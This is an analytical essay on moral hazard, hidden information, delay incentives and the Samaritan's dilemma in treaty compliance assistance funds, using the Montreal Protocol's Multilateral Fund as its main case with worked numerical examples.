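# Moral hazard and conditionality in compliance assistance funds

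## Treaty funds that pay states to comply

A compliance assistance fund is one that a treaty's parties set up or use to pay for what a party needs to meet its obligations. The money may buy new machinery for a factory that must stop using a banned chemical, or pay the officials who count imports of it. The best-known example is the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that deplete the ozone layer. Industrialised countries pay into the Fund and developing countries draw on it.

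The case for paying parties that fail to comply assumes that some fail through incapacity, meaning that they lack money, skills, institutions or control over their territory, despite real effort. Fining a country that has no customs service does not give it one. The other parties also have a selfish reason to pay. A tonne of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) does the same damage to the ozone layer whoever releases it, so a country that has closed its own CFC plants is still harmed if a poorer country keeps its plants running. Money can also bring in states that would otherwise stay outside the treaty. China and India did not join the 1987 treaty at first, but both joined after the parties agreed in 1990 to create the Fund.

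How good this case is depends on why states break treaties in the first place, and scholars have given two quite different answers.

### Incapacity or temptation

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, set out what is now called the managerial view. They assume that states have a general propensity to comply, and they acknowledge that this is an assumption. They argue that no one can measure how often states keep their treaties, or whether states keep them only when it suits them. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They still find the assumption plausible, because reopening a settled decision takes officials' time, so bureaucracies tend to follow the rule. States also negotiate treaties to fit their interests and can decline to sign, and governments generally accept that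 a ratified treaty binds them.

If that is right, most noncompliance needs some explanation other than defiance. Chayes and Chayes offer ambiguous treaty language, limits on parties' capacity to carry out their commitments, and the time it takes to make the social and economic changes a treaty calls for. They suggest treating these as legal defences, which excuse an apparent breach if the state acted in good faith. That condition is important for any fund, because somebody has to judge whether a state's claim of incapacity is true.

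Their evidence that wilful violation is rare is thin. They appeal to "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs" and to the political scientist Robert Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations, which found only forty interesting cases in which keeping an inconvenient commitment was a serious issue. The survey covers only one country, and its count of hard cases doesn't show how many easy promises the government had made.

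Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) defend the enforcement view in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. They accept that compliance is generally good and that punishment is rare, but argue that this does not show punishment is unnecessary, because states choose which treaties to make. They give the analogy of a school board member who goes to concerts in her own district, where budget cuts have left the orchestras with far fewer rehearsals, and in a rival district that kept up its support. She hears roughly as few mistakes in her own district as in the other and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states that cannot or will not punish cheating may make only treaties that nobody much wants to cheat on. One therefore has to control for a treaty's "depth of cooperation", Downs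 and colleagues' term for how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done.

A small model shows why the depth of a treaty should matter. Two states each have tariffs of 100 per cent, and a treaty requires both to cut them by the same proportion. A state that cheats gains for one period, then loses while the other retaliates with high tariffs. The treaty holds only if the loss from retaliation, discounted because it comes later, is at least as large as the gain from cheating. As the agreed cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of both complying, so retaliation has to last longer. In the worked example, two periods of retaliation are enough to support a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and an interest rate of 5 per cent. The finding that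 deeper cuts need longer retaliation depends less on these assumptions, though it does require that each side would gain by cheating while the other complies.

Downs and colleagues also look at actual violations, which incapacity seems to explain poorly. Between the world wars, Japan built warships well above their announced size, in breach of the Washington naval treaty. Under the postwar trade regime, the European Community subsidised oilseed processors and the United States kept quotas on sugar. All of these governments had the means to comply, so technical or financial help would have been irrelevant.

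They count the Montreal Protocol among the shallow treaties, citing economists who found that it largely codified cuts in CFC emissions that polluters were already prepared to make. But the studies they cite date from 1994, and the first limit on CFC use in developing countries took effect only in 1999. Even if the criticism is correct, it applies to what rich countries did early on and doesn't show how deep the treaty was for the countries the Fund pays.

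The managerial and enforcement views disagree more about punishment than about money. On the managerial view, a grant supplies capacity that a state lacks. On the enforcement view, a grant lowers the cost of complying and so reduces the temptation to cheat, and if donors can withhold it, it also gives states something to lose by cheating. The two sides still dispute how many of the states that claim incapacity actually lack capacity. If nearly all of them do, a fund can pay on request and watch mainly for waste, but if many do not, paying on request is a mistake.

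### The Montreal Protocol and its Fund

The Protocol limits the production and consumption of listed chemicals, where consumption means production plus imports minus exports. The original list covered CFCs and halons, the latter being gases used in fire extinguishers. Later amendments added other chemicals, including hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses and do less harm to the ozone layer. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. Each group of chemicals has its own timetable of cuts.

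The Protocol gives developing countries later deadlines. Article 5 applies to any developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person per year. These countries, called Article 5 parties, could delay compliance with the first controls by ten years. They had to end ordinary use of CFCs by 2010, while industrialised countries had to do so by 1996. Article 5 parties also have access to the Multilateral Fund.

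The Protocol also bars parties from trading in the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty, unless the other parties find that the outsider is meeting the controls. A country that stayed out would therefore lose most of its suppliers if it imported refrigerants, or its customers if it exported them. This is a form of enforcement, though it falls on outsiders. It makes the Protocol hard to use as evidence for either school, since one cannot easily tell how much of its record is due to the Fund and how much to the trade rule. The HFC controls raise a similar difficulty. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their initial targets, but for most developing countries the initial target is a freeze, and Downs and colleagues would expect good compliance with a freeze.

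The Fund is run by an Executive Committee of fourteen members, seven from Article 5 parties and seven from other parties. The Committee tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can pass a decision alone. The Committee approves projects and pays agencies, chiefly the World Bank, the UN Development Programme, the UN Environment Programme and the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), to carry them out with the recipient government. It meets twice a year in Montreal, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*. The article carries UNIDO's announcement that the 43 projects, worth $14 million in 22 countries, were approved at a meeting in 2026.

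The Fund pays agreed incremental costs. An incremental cost is the extra cost of complying, beyond what the party would have spent without the treaty. Suppose a refrigerator maker was about to spend $1 million on a new production line anyway, and a line that works without the controlled gas costs $1.4 million. The incremental cost is $400,000, less whatever the firm saves by running the new line. This rule keeps donors from paying for ordinary industrial growth, but it also makes each grant depend on what the firm would have done without the treaty. Nobody can observe that, and the firm usually knows more about it than the Committee does. This is presumably one reason the treaty uses the term *agreed* incremental costs. The parties adopted a list of the kinds of cost that qualify, and the Committee negotiates the sums.

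The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that by June 2026 the Committee had allocated $4.5 billion and approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, and that 86 per cent of the projects are complete. The same page puts actual disbursements at $3.9 billion by 2025. Countries that use only small volumes of the controlled chemicals account for about $350 million of the approvals, and larger users for $3.7 billion. This is roughly the split one would expect from a fund that pays for reductions, since most of the possible reductions are where most of the chemicals are. But it also means that a country with a larger harmful industry can claim a larger grant.

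Donors refill the Fund every three years. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, the Ozone Secretariat announced. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the other $335 million is carryover from earlier periods. The total for 2024–2026 was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). New contributions were higher even for 2021–2023, at $475 million out of a total of $540 million, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks*.

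The treaty's own expert body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, had estimated a much greater need. During the Kigali talks, allAfrica's *Rwanda* gave the panel's latest range as $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, of which the package covers 41 to 57 per cent. The Secretariat nonetheless describes the support as adequate, while EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought the sum too low for the next three years. However, if the $335 million carried over was still unspent, the size of donors' contributions is not the only limit on how fast recipients convert.

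### Countries outside the Fund's reach

Access to the Multilateral Fund depends on a country's status under the Protocol, and this excluded some countries whose difficulties were at least as clear as those of many recipients. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and several of their neighbours were economies in transition, moving from central planning to markets, and their output and public revenue had collapsed after 1991. Because the Protocol did not class them as Article 5 parties, they faced the same CFC deadline as the United States or Germany, had no claim on the Fund, and were even liable to contribute to it.

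Economies in transition depended on the Global Environment Facility (GEF) because they had little money of their own and the treaty's fund was closed to them. The GEF is a multilateral fund that began as a pilot scheme at the World Bank in 1991 and pays for projects on ozone, climate, biodiversity and other environmental matters. It has its own governing council and is not an organ of the Protocol, so the parties could recommend help for a country in breach but could not decide whether to release the money. Russia was the largest recipient among these economies, and its grants came with conditions.

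### The Implementation Committee

Under the Montreal Protocol, the Implementation Committee is the first to consider what to do about a party that misses its targets. The full Meeting of the Parties elects the committee's ten member parties, taking geographical balance into account. A case can begin when another party complains, when the Secretariat notices a problem in the yearly data, or when a party reports that it cannot comply fully despite its best efforts in good faith. Self-reporting fits the managerial view closely, including in its requirement of good faith.

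The Committee is not a court. It examines the data, asks the party for an explanation and usually a plan with dates, and then makes recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties, which decides. In 1992 the parties adopted an indicative list of measures they might take:

- assistance, which includes help with collecting and reporting data, technology transfer, training and money;
- cautions, that is, formal warnings;
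- suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, including those that concern trade, production, technology transfer and the financial mechanism.

The list can accommodate both schools, since a party that cannot comply may get help and one that will not comply may lose its rights, including access to money. But the two look much the same to the Committee. In either case, a government has exceeded its limit and writes to explain that circumstances were difficult. A government that could have met its target without help also has some reason to write that letter. This is one form of the worry about moral hazard, roughly the tendency to try less hard when somebody else will bear part of the consequences of failure. It would arise again under an international agreement on AI if richer parties paid poorer ones to build the inspectorates and technical skills that compliance requires.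 The question is whether a fund can help parties that cannot comply without rewarding others for appearing unable to.

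## What moral hazard means, and the problems mistaken for it

A government can take advantage of a compliance assistance fund in several ways. It can try less hard to comply because the fund will pay for its failures, claim costs higher than its real ones, stay out of the treaty until the offer improves, or expand a harmful industry before anyone measures it. Strictly, only the first of these is moral hazard, though critics tend to use the term for all of them. Treating them as one problem is a practical mistake because each has its own remedy, and the remedy for one can leave another unchanged.

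### Hidden action

Moral hazard occurs when a party makes less effort because someone else will bear part of the loss if it fails, and others cannot fully observe that effort. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, traces the term to fire insurance, which makes owners less careful and can even give them a reason to commit arson. He prefers the term "hidden action" because "moral hazard" fits only some of the cases. In his account, a "principal" sets a payment rule and an "agent" then chooses what to do. The problem arises when the principal cannot see the agent's action and cannot work it out from the outcome, because the outcome depends partly on chance.

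Under a treaty, the fund is the principal and the recipient government is the agent. Smuggling shows why the agent's effort is hard to observe. Kerr (1995), in *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, mentions that a black market in ozone-depleting chemicals grew up in Europe as complying with the controls became more expensive, although no government there had abandoned its commitments. Those governments did not depend on grants, so this was not moral hazard. Moral hazard could arise if a fund had paid to train their customs officers and would pay again if the smuggling continued. Other parties could see the smuggled chemicals but not whether the officers had searched hard and been unlucky or had barely searched, and a government that expected a second grant would have less reason to make them search.

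The usual remedy is conditionality, which makes aid depend on something the recipient must do or achieve. The fund cannot pay directly for effort it cannot see, so it pays more for success than for failure, by an amount that depends on how strongly effort affects the outcome.

Take a government for which serious enforcement costs 3, in money and political trouble, and raises the chance of meeting its target from 0.4 to 0.8. (The figures are invented for illustration.) Let S be what the government receives if it succeeds and F what it receives if it fails. It will make the effort only if

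0.8S + 0.2F − 3 ≥ 0.4S + 0.6F,

which reduces to 0.4(S − F) ≥ 3. Success must therefore pay at least 7.5 more than failure. A second government faces the same cost of 3, but its borders are so porous that effort raises its chance only from 0.1 to 0.2. Now the condition is 0.1(S − F) ≥ 3, and the gap has to be 30.

Offering the second government 30 would have the same expected cost as the first bargain, since 0.2 times 30 and 0.8 times 7.5 both equal 6, but it would achieve less. The fund raises the chance of success by 0.4 in the first country and by only 0.1 in the second, so each additional success costs it 15 in the first and 60 in the second. The second government, which is probably the poorer of the two, also has to spend 3 on an effort that has an 80% chance of failing. Arrow describes the same problem in sharecropping. A fixed rent would give a tenant farmer the strongest reason to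 work hard, but it would also make him bear the full loss from every bad harvest, and he is too poor to do that.

Conditions on assistance motivate a government only when its effort affects the result. If the result depends mostly on things outside the government's control, a strict condition mainly punishes it for bad luck.

Remedial aid, which is help given to a party after it has failed to comply, weakens the incentive to comply by raising the payoff for failure. In the earlier example, the government's effort raises its chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. If success pays 8 and failure pays nothing, the gap between them is wide enough that the government makes the effort. Suppose the donors then add a rescue worth 3 to any party that fails. The gap falls to 5. Effort now leaves the government with 4 on average and idleness leaves it with 5, so it stops trying. The fund would have to raise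 the payment for success to 10.5 to restore the effort. The size of this effect depends on how much the rescue is worth to the government that decides how hard to try. Money that the treasury can spend as it likes narrows the gap by its full amount, while a team of foreign auditors, whom the government may regard as a nuisance, probably narrows it much less. A fund can therefore help failing parties without destroying the incentive, but it has to choose the form of help carefully.

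The fund could also help the government with porous borders by paying for a milestone, meaning a stated result with a date and a method of checking, such as a licensing office that answers every import application within a month. Holmstrom (1979) asked whether extra information about an agent's actions could improve a contract that pays on the final outcome alone, and in this example it clearly could. Suppose the government reaches the milestone nine times in ten with effort and three times in ten without it. The bonus then need only be 3 divided by 0.6, or 5, compared with 30 when the fund pays on the final target. But the government may build an efficient licensing office while the smuggling continues, so a milestone is useful only if reaching it is related to compliance.

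### Paying parties to be late

The most common criticism of compliance funds is that they encourage parties to delay, which can happen even when nobody hides anything. Suppose complying costs a party 10. A fund will contribute 8, but only to parties that have not yet complied, and waiting for the grant costs the party 3 in lost trade and pressure from other governments. Complying now costs the party 10, while waiting and then complying costs 10 + 3 − 8 = 5, so it waits. The cost of complying is the same either way, so a party waits whenever the grant is larger than the cost of waiting.

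The party would still wait even if the donors knew every one of these figures, because payment depends on being noncompliant. Donors can easily adopt such a rule with good intentions, because a party that has already complied doesn't seem to need help. Sida's *Incentive Analysis* (2002), a summary of research on projects that the Swedish aid agency supported, describes something close to this in an Indian forestry project, whose owners had "incentives to receive aid but to delay reform".

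If the fund reimburses early movers equally, acting now costs 10 − 8 = 2 and waiting still costs 5, so the party acts. But the fund then also pays parties that would have acted without it. Suppose there are ten parties. The delay itself would cost six of them 3 each and the other four 9 each, perhaps because those four export to countries that would stop buying from them. Under the original rule, the four act at once and receive nothing, while the six wait and collect 48 between them. Under equal reimbursement, all ten act at once and the fund pays 80. The additional 32 goes entirely to the four parties whose behaviour has not changed. The fund has therefore paid about 5.3 extra for each of the six parties it persuaded to act sooner, which is worthwhile only if a year of delay does enough damage.

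The incremental cost rule would not prevent these windfalls, because it compares what a party spends with what it would have spent without the *treaty*, not without the *grant*. The four early movers did bear that extra cost, but they would have borne it without the grant too. A fund can limit the waste by refusing to reimburse anything a party did before negotiations began. It can't eliminate the waste without knowing which parties would have acted anyway, and parties have every reason to say that they would not have.

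Donors who dislike windfalls can instead announce that latecomers will get nothing, which looks cheaper. If a party in the example puts the chance of a grant at p, it waits only when 8p is more than 3, so the donors need to convince it that the chance is below three in eight, which is hard to do.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

In *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, first published in 1975, the economist James Buchanan (2025) considers a helper who cannot bring herself to refuse. An essay in the economics magazine ProMarket explains his reasoning. The Samaritan gives money to someone in need, hoping that he will then find work, but he takes the money and doesn't work. Buchanan thinks the man would change his ways if she stopped giving, but in the meantime she would have to watch him go hungry. So she keeps paying, and he has no reason to change.

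Donors to an ozone fund can face this problem even if they feel no compassion for the recipient. Suppose a recipient reaches its final deadline with a CFC plant still running. Another year of the plant's emissions would do the donors damage worth 20, and a further grant of 8 would close it. Before the deadline, the donors do best to threaten to refuse the grant, but once it has passed they do best to pay, because the grant is smaller than the damage. A recipient that can make the same comparison will have foreseen this. The threat therefore becomes less credible as the donors' potential losses from the pollution increase.

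The Samaritan's dilemma is often mistaken for moral hazard because the recipient's conduct looks the same in both. Under moral hazard, donors cannot tell whether the recipient tried, whereas in the Samaritan's dilemma they may know that it did not and pay anyway. Better monitoring would therefore not solve the Samaritan's dilemma.

Buchanan assumes that the Samaritan helps in order to change the recipient's behaviour and gets no satisfaction from giving itself. If she did, she might be content to pay an idle man for ever, and his idleness would pose no dilemma for her. Buchanan's assumption suits a government that wants fewer CFCs. It suits an aid agency less well if the agency treats spending its budget as an achievement. Two-thirds of the Sida staff whom researchers interviewed said that managers actively monitored how fast money went out.

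Buchanan's own answer was "strategic courage", a willingness to bear the pain of refusing now to get better behaviour later, or failing that, an ethic of helping only those who make an effort. He doubted that people had enough of either and thought they had become "soft". A treaty should probably not depend on courage, and the more promising remedy is a rule that takes the decision away from whoever will feel the pain of refusing. Dughera and Marciano (2025), in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, write that Buchanan also recommended institutions that avoid personal involvement. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* uses an association formed to govern poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s as evidence that private organisations can adopt such rules. Sovereign donors are harder to bind than one city's charities and, as Svensson points out in *The Institutional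 Economics of Foreign Aid*, face political constraints at home and in the recipient country. Handing the decision to an international agency may only move the dilemma there, which is the concern of *The Samaritan bureaucracy in international transfers*.

Whether donors withhold an instalment depends heavily on the default. Withholding takes courage every time if the money goes out unless they vote to stop it, but they can do it by taking no action if the money stays in the bank until someone certifies the result.

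Reimbursing early movers equally removes the gain from waiting without requiring donors to refuse anyone. Latecomers still get their 8, but so does everyone else. This advantage can be easy to overlook because of the policy's cost.

### Hidden type

Adverse selection comes from facts about a party that only it knows and that were fixed before the bargain, such as how cheaply it can close its factories. *Moral Hazard* (1999), a textbook chapter, distinguishes this from moral hazard by timing. In moral hazard, both sides have the same information when they agree on a contract, and then one of them does something the other can't see.

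Kerr's paper is about hidden type. She models an environmental treaty as a contract between a "core" of rich countries, which want more protection, and a "non-core" country, which must be paid to provide it. Providing an amount of protection q costs the non-core country μq + cq²/2. Everyone knows c, but only the non-core country knows μ, so only it knows whether its costs are high or low. Kerr assumes that everyone can observe q, so the model has no moral hazard. The core still overpays, even with perfect measurement of q, because a country with low costs gains by posing as one with high costs.

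Another example with invented figures shows why the problem is hard to get rid of. Two countries can each eliminate 100 tonnes of a chemical, one at a cost of 2 per tonne and the other at 5. A fund that knew these costs would pay 200 and 500, for a total of 700. If it has to ask the countries for their costs, both will answer 5 and it will pay 1,000.

Instead of asking, the fund can let each country choose between two contracts, one paying 200 for eliminating 40 tonnes and the other a little over 320 for eliminating all 100. The high-cost country takes the small contract because it breaks even on it and would lose about 180 on the large one. The low-cost country would gain 120 on the small contract, because 40 tonnes cost it only 80. It gains slightly more than 120 on the large contract, so it takes that one and reveals that its costs are low. The fund now pays about 520 in total but gets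 only 140 tonnes. If it asked the high-cost country to eliminate more, the small contract would become more tempting to the low-cost country, and the fund would have to raise the payment on the large contract as well.

Kerr derives the general result that the country with the lowest costs provides the efficient amount and keeps a surplus, while countries with higher costs provide less than is efficient. Arrow finds the same pattern in the prices of a utility that can't tell its heavy users from its light ones, so the result isn't specific to treaties. Every country must eventually reach zero under the Montreal Protocol, so a smaller contract would in practice have to mean slower reductions.

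Kerr's preferred remedy is to sign early, before the countries know their own costs. A country whose costs might turn out to be low expects to earn a surplus if they do, so it will give something up at the start for that chance. The core thus recovers the surplus in advance and has no reason to distort what it asks for later. The London negotiations of 1990, which created the Multilateral Fund, came fairly close to this, because many developing countries then knew little about how much CFC they used and even less about what giving it up would cost. A large payment from poor countries to rich ones would have been politically hopeless. Kerr suggests that the recipients' promises to report data and meet later targets served in its place, though in 1995 she thought it extremely uncertain how far anyone would hold them to the targets.

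Where early signature is no longer possible, the fund can still make verifiable data a condition of entry, as the Protocol did. Kerr says this reduces the problem without eliminating it. Many of the Fund's first grants paid for surveys of what each country used and where it might cut. The surveys recorded some of this information, but Kerr notes that governments and firms may also have learned things about their own costs from them that they could then withhold. A party that expects to negotiate again has another reason not to disclose low costs, since doing so would reduce its next grant.

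### Hold-up and inflated baselines

A party engages in hold-up when it withholds its participation to get better terms. Unlike overstating costs, this does not depend on hiding information. By 1990 the industrialised countries needed the developing countries to join the agreement, because growth in the developing countries could cancel out the industrialised countries' cuts. India and China were large enough that the threat of trade sanctions would not force them to join, and Kerr reports that they fought hard for favourable terms before agreeing to sign. Small countries that depended on trade lacked this leverage, and she thinks some of them may have gained little from the agreement or lost by it.

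Whether India and China were exploiting their position is debatable. Developing countries objected that they had not helped to design the Protocol and had not caused the problem. A country that asks to be paid for solving a problem that others caused isn't obviously behaving badly. Hold-up describes a bargaining position, and the price it produces may be fair.

Kerr proposes that a country with strong bargaining power get a lump sum for joining, and that the fund then treat its projects like anyone else's. If the fund instead rewards the country with more approved projects or more say over where the money goes, the money no longer goes where it achieves most. Kerr adds that large countries may have received such favours for other reasons. The drawback of a lump sum is that donors cannot withhold it later, so they cannot use it to reward anything the country does after joining.

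Baseline inflation means raising production, consumption or capacity during the years used to set the baseline, the level from which reductions and payments are counted. The London terms, as Kerr sets them out, froze an Article 5 party's CFC consumption at its 1995–97 average or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. The parties agreed on this in 1990, so recipients knew five years ahead which years would count. A country of 50 million people that used 0.1 kilograms per person, or 5,000 tonnes in all, could triple its consumption before reaching the ceiling, and would then start its reductions from 15,000 tonnes. We would need evidence from the Fund's record, beyond the rule itself, to tell whether recipients did this.

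This is similar to arson in Arrow's account of fire insurance, since the party increases a loss that someone else will pay for. Outsiders may be able to see all of the extra consumption, but they can't see the reason for it, because consumption also rises when a country gets richer and buys more refrigerators.

The remedy is to measure from years that ended before anyone knew they would serve as the baseline. The Protocol did this for industrialised countries, whose freeze was based on 1986, the year before the treaty was signed. Doing the same for developing countries would have held them to consumption levels from a time when few of their people owned a refrigerator, and the London terms deliberately left them room to meet "basic needs". The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms was a compromise that allowed growth but limited how much a party could gain by exaggerating it.

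### A government that underfunds its own regulator

The definitions are easy to apply to cases invented to fit them, but harder to apply to the following case. A finance ministry cuts the country's chemicals inspectorate from 40 posts to 15. Two years later, the environment ministry tells the Implementation Committee that it can't police its import quotas and asks for help. The environment ministry is telling the truth, because 15 inspectors cannot do the work.

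The inspectorate's lack of capacity doesn't show that the state lacks capacity too. A state can plead incapacity only if it has made a real effort to comply, and the party to the treaty is the whole state, including its finance ministry. If the state could have paid for the 25 lost posts but preferred to spend the money elsewhere, it has not made that effort and its plea fails, however hard the remaining inspectors work. Chayes and Chayes set much the same requirement, since they would excuse a breach only where the state acted in good faith.

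This is less clearly moral hazard. The cut is in the published budget, so the action isn't hidden. It fits better with what Arrow calls hidden information, where the principal may be able to see the action but cannot tell whether it was appropriate. Public revenue may have collapsed and every agency lost the same proportion of its staff, or the ministry may have spared the other agencies and cut this one because it expected foreigners to make up the difference. Only in the second case did the prospect of aid weaken the party's effort, as the definition requires. The ministry might also care nothing for the ozone layer and have cut the posts even if no fund had existed. That would be unwillingness rather than incapacity or moral hazard, and Downs and colleagues think this sort of noncompliance is common. Donors might still decide to pay such a government, but they would not be relieving a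 shortage.

Whether the cut to the inspectorate's budget reflects moral hazard depends on what the ministry would have done without the prospect of aid, which nobody can observe. But a fund can look for indirect evidence. It can check whether the inspectorate's share of the whole budget fell, which a general collapse of revenue would not by itself explain, and whether the cut came before or after the fund was proposed. Neither check is conclusive, but together they would reveal the more obvious cases.

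Aid to the inspectorate also raises the problem of fungibility, because a government can take a grant for one purpose and move its own money to another. *How Does Foreign Aid Affect the Incentives of Public Bureaucracies?* models fungibility together with moral hazard, in a game between a public agency that wants above all to survive and a donor that wants to lend more. Neither therefore has a strong interest in finding that the agency no longer needs support.

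Suppose an adequate inspectorate costs 10 a year and the government was spending 6 before anyone proposed a fund. If the fund fills whatever gap it finds, the government can cut its own contribution to 3. The fund then pays 7 instead of 4, the inspectorate is no better off, and the treasury has saved 3. If the fund instead pays 2 for every 3 the government spends, the same cut reduces the grant from 4 to 2 and leaves the inspectorate with half of what it needs. The government therefore loses aid by underfunding its regulator. The researchers who studied Sida made a related recommendation, that project owners commit some of their own assets so that they have a stake in how the money is used.

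Matching would be harsh on a government whose revenue had collapsed. The fund could allow for that by requiring a fixed share of the budget instead of a fixed sum, and by contributing more itself when total revenue falls. It would have to base the share on years before the fund was proposed. Otherwise a government could do the reverse of baseline inflation, cutting the inspectorate early so that the lower figure is treated as normal.

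The fund needs conditions on results because even a well-funded inspectorate may have quiet instructions not to inspect anything. But with 15 inspectors, effort may raise the chance of meeting the quota only from 0.1 to 0.2, so the reward for success would have to be very large to motivate that effort. The fund does better to pay the government first for filling the posts, which it can do if it chooses, and to attach money to the quota once there are enough inspectors for their work to make a difference.

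## Did the Multilateral Fund reward delay or growth in harmful production?

Critics say the Multilateral Fund gave developing countries a reason to delay converting their factories and to build more factories that would need converting. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, raises both worries, although she thinks the treaty has worked remarkably well. She writes that developing countries may forgo steps they would have taken anyway if they can get others to pay. She adds that the main producers gained little by limiting output, since they expected the Fund to cover the cost of stopping later.

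The accusation that the Fund rewarded delay requires three premises: the Fund pays those who have not yet converted, recipients can choose when to convert, and waiting costs them less than the grant is worth. It also draws on a fourth, that the Fund can't see how hard recipients are trying, but the accusation could be true without it, since nobody hid anything in the earlier example of a party that waits for its grant.

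### Waiting for a grant

The Fund does mostly pay for conversions that have not yet happened, though its newest rules, for HFCs, soften this slightly. According to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025), a firm that switched from HCFCs to HFCs with its own money before 2025 can get a grant for its next switch, to a low-warming gas, on the same terms as a firm that has never converted. It is not reimbursed for the first switch. If the Fund paid for a competitor's switch to HFCs, that competitor can also claim the next grant. A firm that went straight to a low-warming gas at its own expense has no conversion left to claim for.

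The Committee also offers some money for faster cuts. For the countries that use least, grants for the first 10 per cent cut in HFCs run from $135,000 to $360,000. A country gets 20 per cent more if it commits to cutting 10 per cent from its actual use in the baseline years. This is harder than cutting 10 per cent from the treaty's HFC baseline, which includes an allowance for HCFCs, so a country can be 10 per cent below it while using more HFCs than before.

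Recipient countries had the most freedom over timing before July 1999, when the freeze on their CFC consumption took effect. Until then the only limit was a ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person, and a country could carry on as before without missing a deadline. After that, the treaty set a minimum pace. Some countries chose to move faster even in the early years. DeSombre names Mexico and Venezuela, which took an early interest in following the industrialised countries' timetable and did so to some extent. Both could apply to the Fund, so the prospect of a grant did not lead every recipient to delay.

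Exporters had less choice, because their customers in industrialised countries were giving up CFCs. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995) sets out a rule that took account of this. A firm that sold up to 10 per cent of its output to industrialised countries could claim its full incremental cost. For each percentage point above 10, the Committee cut the grant by 1 per cent of that cost, and a firm that exported more than 70 per cent to those countries got nothing. A refrigerator maker whose conversion had an incremental cost of $400,000 would receive $280,000 if it exported 40 per cent of its output to those countries, and $160,000 if it exported 70 per cent.

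Whatever the Committee's reasons, this rule reduces the windfall to firms that would have converted anyway, without relying on firms to say what they would have done. It uses exports, averaged over three years, as a rough sign that a firm would have converted without help. The drawback is that a firm suddenly loses $160,000 just above 70 per cent, so a firm near the line has a reason to export slightly less before it applies.

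The Fund had a good deal of information about what happened inside factories. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (1993) describes how the Committee refused to finance costs that an applicant had counted twice. The Committee also required the destruction of replaced machines, presumably so that nobody else could use them with CFCs. DeSombre reports that at its third meeting the Committee rejected every work programme the agencies had submitted, because they were confusing and overlapped. Citing a 1996 assessment she wrote with Joanne Kauffman, subtitled "Partial Success Story", she adds that the Committee then let the Fund's secretariat send weak proposals back for revision.

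The Fund could monitor factories more easily than governments. A project file could show that a foam factory had new machines, but not whether the ministry was enforcing its import limits. Kelly (2004), in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, an evaluation for the World Bank, reports that the Fund had no formal monitoring and evaluation system until 1997. Kelly also concludes that paying project by project did little to convince countries to cut consumption nationally. This conclusion needs some caution because the evaluation gives no figures for it and the Bank had been promoting the national plans that came next. Still, it is what one would expect if the Fund could observe factories much better than policy.

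Delaying the switch from CFCs cost little in the 1990s, though only partly because of the Fund. CFCs were inexpensive and safe to handle, and their replacements were getting cheaper. *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015) traces the price of HFC-134a, the main replacement for the CFC most common in refrigeration. Early estimates were three to eight times the price of CFCs. The chemical companies ICI and DuPont opened the first commercial plants in 1990, and other producers soon followed. By 2015, HFC-134a cost a little more than twice what CFCs had cost in the 1980s, adjusted for inflation.

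Even a firm with no hope of a grant would have had a reason to let others convert first, because it could learn from their experience. The parties intended the grace period partly to give developing countries time for this learning. Late conversion is therefore weak evidence that anyone delayed to get funding.

Some of the delay came from the donors and the agencies. In November 1995 the Fund had about $1 million left to commit of the $445 million it had received. Project requests exceeded the year's pledges, and the Committee warned the parties that the shortage could slow phase-out unnecessarily. According to figures in UNEP's 1995 report, contributors had paid 79 per cent of their pledges since 1991. Eight economies in transition, which could hardly afford to contribute, owed about three-quarters of the arrears for 1991–1994.

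The agencies were slow to spend the money that did arrive. They had spent $97 million of the $422 million allocated to them, or 23 per cent. The World Bank's first project under the Protocol, worth only $500,000, took a year to prepare and get approved by the Bank's board, according to Kelly. The agencies also competed for large factories that were ready to convert, which left thousands of small workshops until later. A workshop that still used CFCs in 2004 may simply have been waiting its turn for funding.

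The Fund also differed from the earlier example, in which a party could get a grant only by waiting. Developing countries could apply from 1991, eight years before their first limit, and when money ran short in 1995 the Committee decided to fund projects already recommended before new ones. Governments that wanted grants therefore had a reason to apply early, which weakens the accusation. The Fund probably did slow some conversions, because a firm that expected a grant had little reason to start before it came. But faster agencies could have shortened this delay between application and payment, and it doesn't show that governments did less in order to qualify.

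### What it cost to bring in China and India

The best evidence that countries used their position to get more money predates the Fund's first payments. During the 1990 London negotiations, China and India made their ratification conditional on a larger fund. Kelly reports that they required a commitment to raise the total for 1991–1993 from $160 million to $240 million.

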